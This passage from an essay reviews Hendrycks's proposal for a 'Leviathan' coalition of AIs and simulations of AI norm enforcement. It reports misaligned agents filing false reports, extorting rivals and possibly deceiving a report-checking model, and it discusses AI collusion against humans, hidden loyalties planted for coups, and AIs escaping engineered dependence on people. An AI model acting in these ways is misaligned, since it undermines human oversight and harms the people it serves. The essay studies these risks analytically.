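A coalition would often depend on its members' reports about one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested such reporting in three simulations: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. In one version, half the agents ran on models trained on bad advice or insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks too. The simplest enforcement rule removed any agent that another agent reported.

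The badly behaved agents used this rule against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they filed many false reports, although their training had nothing to do with reporting, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the terms used above, q and e were almost equal, so the punishment did little to favour good conduct. In the fishery, the same kind of agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing hurt them too. This suggests that agents report more accurately when the offence also harms them. But agents prompted to win by any means still filed false reports, which got most of the fishery's agents removed within three rounds.

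Having a small language model check each report helped in every setting. The most consistent results came from also tracking each reporter's record. An agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones had a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets the weight of a false report. The enforcement system ignored reports from agents with poor reputations unless others backed them up. Every agent starts at two thirds. If k is 3, one false report halves this to one third, and the agent needs six accurate reports to recover. After a second false report it needs 18 accurate ones in all. An agent therefore can't earn credit with a few honest reports and then spend it on false ones.

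This rule ranked first or second among five in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A harsher rule, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, worked better against some of the most blatant abusers. But in one chatbot test it did worse than removing agents at random, because it also removed honest agents that had made mistakes.

Hendrycks's textbook warns that reputation systems invite extortion, since an agent can threaten to damage another's reputation. Ye and Steinhardt saw rare cases of this kind, in which badly behaved agents threatened competitors or tried to recruit other agents to report them. Their remedies rely on a central system that checks reports and removes agents. A Leviathan would have to give this job to some of its members or divide it among them, and a capable defector might try to deceive the model that checks reports.

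### From simulated penalties to deployed AIs

There is some evidence that AI agents outside the laboratory comment on one another's conduct. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments on a social network for AI agents. About 18 percent of the posts contained wording typical of instructions, and these drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts. But the study identified both instructions and warnings by keywords, so it can't show whether the instructions were dangerous or whether any agent heeded the warnings. A warning also does little harm to the agent it targets, so warnings alone would not change which agents spread.

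Simulations are good at exposing weak rules. If a few dozen simulated agents can turn a reporting system against their rivals, more capable agents can probably do the same. But simulations can't measure how strongly a coalition's penalties would affect selection among deployed AIs, because the experimenters decide what counts as success and what follows from it. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a removed agent stops earning, but no successor inherits its rivals' traits. With real products, a developer might keep a model that other agents shun because its customers like the results, or might retrain it to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

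A more informative experiment would let agents sanction one another while the experimenters replaced failing agents with altered copies of successful ones. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* already replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. Adding sanctions and letting agents hide their actions would test whether enforcement makes them more cooperative or only better at hiding what they do.

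## Concentrated power, collusion and the place of humans

A coalition of AIs that became good at punishing defectors would hold a great deal of power, and humans would have to live alongside it. Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan isn't foolproof. He warns that power may become concentrated in a few AIs, that the members may collude against humans, and that humans may have little to offer in return for the coalition's protection.

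Published criticism of the Leviathan itself is scarce. Boudry and Friederich, and Cowen in a post on Marginal Revolution, concentrate on Hendrycks's claim that selection favours selfish AIs. Hendrycks himself raises the most direct objections to the Leviathan, and most of the others come from people who write about AI and power without mentioning his proposal.

### Power in a few hands

Hendrycks writes that a Leviathan would work less well if power were as unequal among AIs as wealth is among people. In his comparison, eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of the world.

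In his 2025 textbook, Hendrycks compares two possible futures. In one, a single AI becomes dominant (a "singleton"). In the other, a diverse ecosystem contains many AIs with similar abilities, and none is stronger for long than all the rest combined. A singleton is more likely if one organisation monopolises advanced AI, or if one AI improves so suddenly that it can stop the others from catching up. Falling development costs make an ecosystem more likely.

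A large advantage of a singleton is that whoever controls it has no serious rivals, so nobody needs to rush unsafe systems into use. The arms races and overfishing that led Hendrycks to propose a Leviathan would mostly disappear. But if the singleton pursues a dangerous goal, or its owner wants to impose their values permanently, no comparable AI can stop it. The singleton also has little reason to cooperate with people, because it needs no allies.

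A diverse ecosystem of AIs can survive the failure of one member, much as a farm with several crops can survive a disease that kills one of them. "Watchdog" AIs can look for dangerous AIs of similar strength. But AIs that react to one another can set off events nobody planned, such as a war that military AIs escalate before anyone can intervene. An ecosystem also provides the variety that natural selection needs, and on Hendrycks's account, competition among many different AIs produces selfish ones. This is awkward for the Leviathan, which depends on that diversity.

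Hendrycks suggests that simpler AIs might find a weakness in a more capable one, just as viruses can kill humans, who are far more complex. The most powerful AIs might therefore rise and fall as empires have, without any becoming a singleton. This is more optimistic than his 2023 paper, where he worried that AIs might have few weaknesses to exploit.

Power could also become concentrated in the people who control AIs, even if no single AI is especially strong. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this might happen. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AIs could replace them and obey one person. The head of an AI company could also order its AIs to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. Eventually, AIs with the same hidden loyalty could be running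 military systems. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI. It recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers and let no one person direct enough military AIs to stage a coup.

If one company trained all ten AIs in a coalition and gave them a shared secret loyalty, they would amount to a single agent, even if each had a different owner. A coalition with independent members could restore some of the protection that Forethought fears losing, because its AIs could refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers sometimes do. Their developers would have to train them to refuse and make sure that nobody could secretly undo the training.

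Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who will control the people who control AI. He describes a tail risk in which AI companies become powerful enough to threaten whole countries by cutting off AI they can't do without. A Leviathan could make the same threat, since its main sanction is to stop dealing with an offender. It could use that sanction against a government as easily as against a rogue agent.

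*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues against accepting such power even if the AIs that hold it are kind. It responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested, with much uncertainty, that AIs might one day give people resources according to what the AIs thought worth rewarding. The essay compares this to a parent rewarding children and considers it close to benevolent dictatorship. It argues that nobody, including a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents.

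The essay doesn't discuss a coalition of AIs. A Leviathan would have checks and balances of a sort, but only among its members. Even if no AI could dominate the others, the coalition as a whole might still decide what everyone else received, and people outside it would have no more say than the subjects of Hobbes's sovereign.

### Cooperation against humans

Hendrycks writes that helping AIs cooperate would be catastrophic if they decided to collude against humans. His own theory gives some reason to expect such collusion. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack outsiders without mercy, and he thinks AIs are more likely to treat one another as members of their group than to treat humans that way.

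However, he argues in an appendix that selfish agents don't always collude. An agent that meets a very different one may spread its own information better by competing. AIs resemble one another more than they resemble humans, but they may still differ enough to be rivals.

According to Hendrycks's textbook, collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, can communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can see what each has done. It is also easier when the plan still works if some of them drop out, and when they all know that these conditions hold.

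A Leviathan needs most of the same conditions. Its members have to share reports about defectors, remember how others behaved and keep enforcing the rules when one member leaves. A conspiracy could use the channels that engineers build for this purpose. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a few agents tried to recruit others against their competitors. Hendrycks wants cooperation among AIs to be transparent, but AIs could be transparent to one another while people understood little of what they agreed to. The main protections left are the number of members and the differences between them.

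The best reply is that a secret plot is fragile. If people could stop it once they heard about it, every AI that knew of it would have to keep quiet, and the textbook lists a need for everyone's participation among the things that impede collusion. For example, if 20 AIs knew of a plot and each independently had a 10 percent chance of telling a human, the chance that all 20 would stay silent would be only about 12 percent. This gives developers a reason to let members report to people privately, without going through the coalition. But the reply fails if the AIs have grown so strong that they no longer need to keep the plot secret.

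### Many AIs or one

Hendrycks admits that a Leviathan replaces the danger from a single agent with dangers from the system as a whole. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less risky than one powerful AI. He gives little argument for this modest claim in the 2023 paper, but the fragility of secret plots supports it. The textbook adds further support by pointing out that humans might find some AIs willing to work with them if there were several powerful ones.

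Both arguments weaken if the AIs share a model. If the 20 AIs in the example are copies that always make the same decision, the chance that they all stay silent is 90 percent instead of 12 percent. A flaw in training could also give them all the same bad goal. Giving the AIs different owners and instructions would help less than it appears to, because the shared model would still determine much of their behavior.

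Different models from one developer can also share weaknesses, because the same people and tools produced them. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. It also notes that only a few organisations develop the most advanced AI, so a coalition with thousands of members might have only a handful of independent origins. Judging the coalition's safety would require counting those origins rather than its members.

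Even AIs with independent origins and conflicting goals might agree on how to treat humans. European powers that distrusted one another still agreed on rules for dividing Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no Africans took part. If no AI in a coalition has a goal that depends on human welfare, the members can settle their disputes in ways that harm humans. Differing goals protect people only if some members want people to do well or would benefit from siding with them.

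### What humans have to offer

Hendrycks says that a Leviathan can't be fully independent of humans, because its members might then collude in ways that harm people. He therefore wants a symbiotic relationship, in which both sides benefit, though he adds that it may be closer to a parasitic one. He concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AIs.

His model for such an unequal partnership is coral. Most reef-building corals contain algae that make food from sunlight. The coral gives the algae shelter and the compounds they need to make it. In return, the algae produce oxygen, help remove waste and give the coral up to 90 percent of the organic material they make. Hendrycks doesn't say which partner stands for humans, but on the hopeful reading they are the coral, which gives fairly little and receives a great deal.

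The comparison is encouraging because the algae don't need to care about the coral, though they do get something from it. For now, people have something similar to offer AIs, since they supply chips, electricity and data centres and decide which models to run. An AI population that could build and run its own data centres would no longer need people. The study Hendrycks cites for the 90 percent figure is also about how the partnership between algae and coral breaks down in warm water, so even a close symbiosis can fail when conditions change.

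Elsewhere in the 2023 paper, he notes that bacteria in the human gut help with digestion but tend to multiply out of control when antibiotics kill the other bacteria around them. This supports part of the case for a Leviathan, since competitors help keep each kind of bacterium in check, but it also shows how quickly a useful partner can become harmful once those competitors are gone.

Hendrycks says such coevolution depends on how often the partners interact, how fast each can evolve compared with the other, and how much each affects the other's spread. AIs could evolve far faster than humans, and he expects humans to end up slowing them down, because AIs will do things more efficiently alone. He therefore suggests artificially making AIs depend on humans. Developers might make it hard for AIs to spread without people, or build them so they can't function properly unless people are doing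 well.

This exposes the remedy to the selection pressure it is meant to counter. An AI that escapes the dependence can act faster and with fewer resources than one that respects it, so selection favours escape. Hendrycks accepts that evolutionary pressure may eventually defeat any such constraint. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by biologists, makes a similar argument. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they want AI reproduction to stay under absolute and centralised human control, because AIs will evolve to exploit the weak point in any partial measure. Their advice would leave little room for AIs that regulate one another's evolution.

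Hendrycks replies that an imposed dependence could still help in the short term, until relations between humans and AIs settle down and people know better what they want. How long it would last depends on how fast AIs are copied and changed, so it works best while people still set the pace, which is also when they need it least. Suppose one AI in a million has escaped the dependence, and such AIs multiply 10 percent faster than the others in each round of copying. They will make up half the population after about 145 rounds. That is more than 70 years if people develop every new model and each round takes six months, but about a day if AIs develop their own successors and each round takes ten minutes.

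A Leviathan might slow the process by punishing members that escaped. An AI that escapes a burdensome dependence gains an advantage over the others, so they have a reason to object. But they would all benefit from escaping it together, and a coalition able to enforce a rule against escape could also agree to drop it.

In an essay for TIME, Hendrycks argued that people will come to rely on AIs that they are less likely to switch off, partly because AIs may become embedded in power grids and other vital systems. A human member of a Leviathan might keep the right to shut the other members down, but find that using it would cause too much disruption.

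Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control without any conspiracy. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If AIs did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to represent its citizens. People might grow richer for a time while losing influence, which would make the change easy to miss. Carvalho similarly expects that elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

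Both works are relevant to the Leviathan's human members, though neither discusses the Leviathan itself. A coalition could follow its founding rules, keep people on its councils and punish every defector, and still pay less and less attention to what those people want.

*All Watched Over* is more hopeful. It argues that the economy is ultimately about what people value, and that voters and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency to keep their freedom. But Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing humans with AIs to lose out to those who don't. Choosing freedom over efficiency would therefore require competitors to agree to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and Hendrycks's short-term dependence isn't one.

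### From AI coalitions to rival states

Two years after proposing the Leviathan, Hendrycks relied mainly on governments to resist domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on the claim that no major power will let a rival build a vastly superior AI. A rival that kept control of the AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case.

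Rival states could start by spying on an AI project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors think each state will hold back because it expects this response. To keep a crisis from spreading, they recommend agreeing in advance on what each step means and placing large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that AIs might inspect a rival's site and report only whether the rival was keeping its commitments.

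Such deterrence works by threatening chips and buildings, which are harder to hide or copy than software. It is less effective against an AI that has already escaped and spread, so Hendrycks and colleagues hope to prevent escapes by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To counter the slower loss of control that Hendrycks described in 2023, they propose better forecasting and a legal duty on AI agents to act loyally for the people they serve.

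The strategy replaces the Leviathan as the main defence against domination, but its rules for AI agents keep some of the Leviathan's tools. Each agent would have an identifier that ties it to a person or organisation under human oversight, and agents would normally refuse to trade with any agent that lacked one. They would be shunning it much as a coalition shuns a defector, but the standard would be whether humans answer for the agent. Reputation records, insurance and deposits would give agents further reasons to behave well. During automated AI research, AIs would also check one another's code for hidden flaws. But the strategy leaves judgement and enforcement largely to human institutions, and it recommends against giving AIs rights for the foreseeable future.

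Because humans may have little to offer, Hendrycks and colleagues also make a new proposal to give each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that person could activate the share or lease it to others, so people could withhold computing power much as workers can now withhold labour. This would be another imposed dependence on humans, and anyone who found a way to run AIs without the keys would gain an advantage. But governments can count and inspect chips, so this dependence might last longer than one that exists only in an AI's code.
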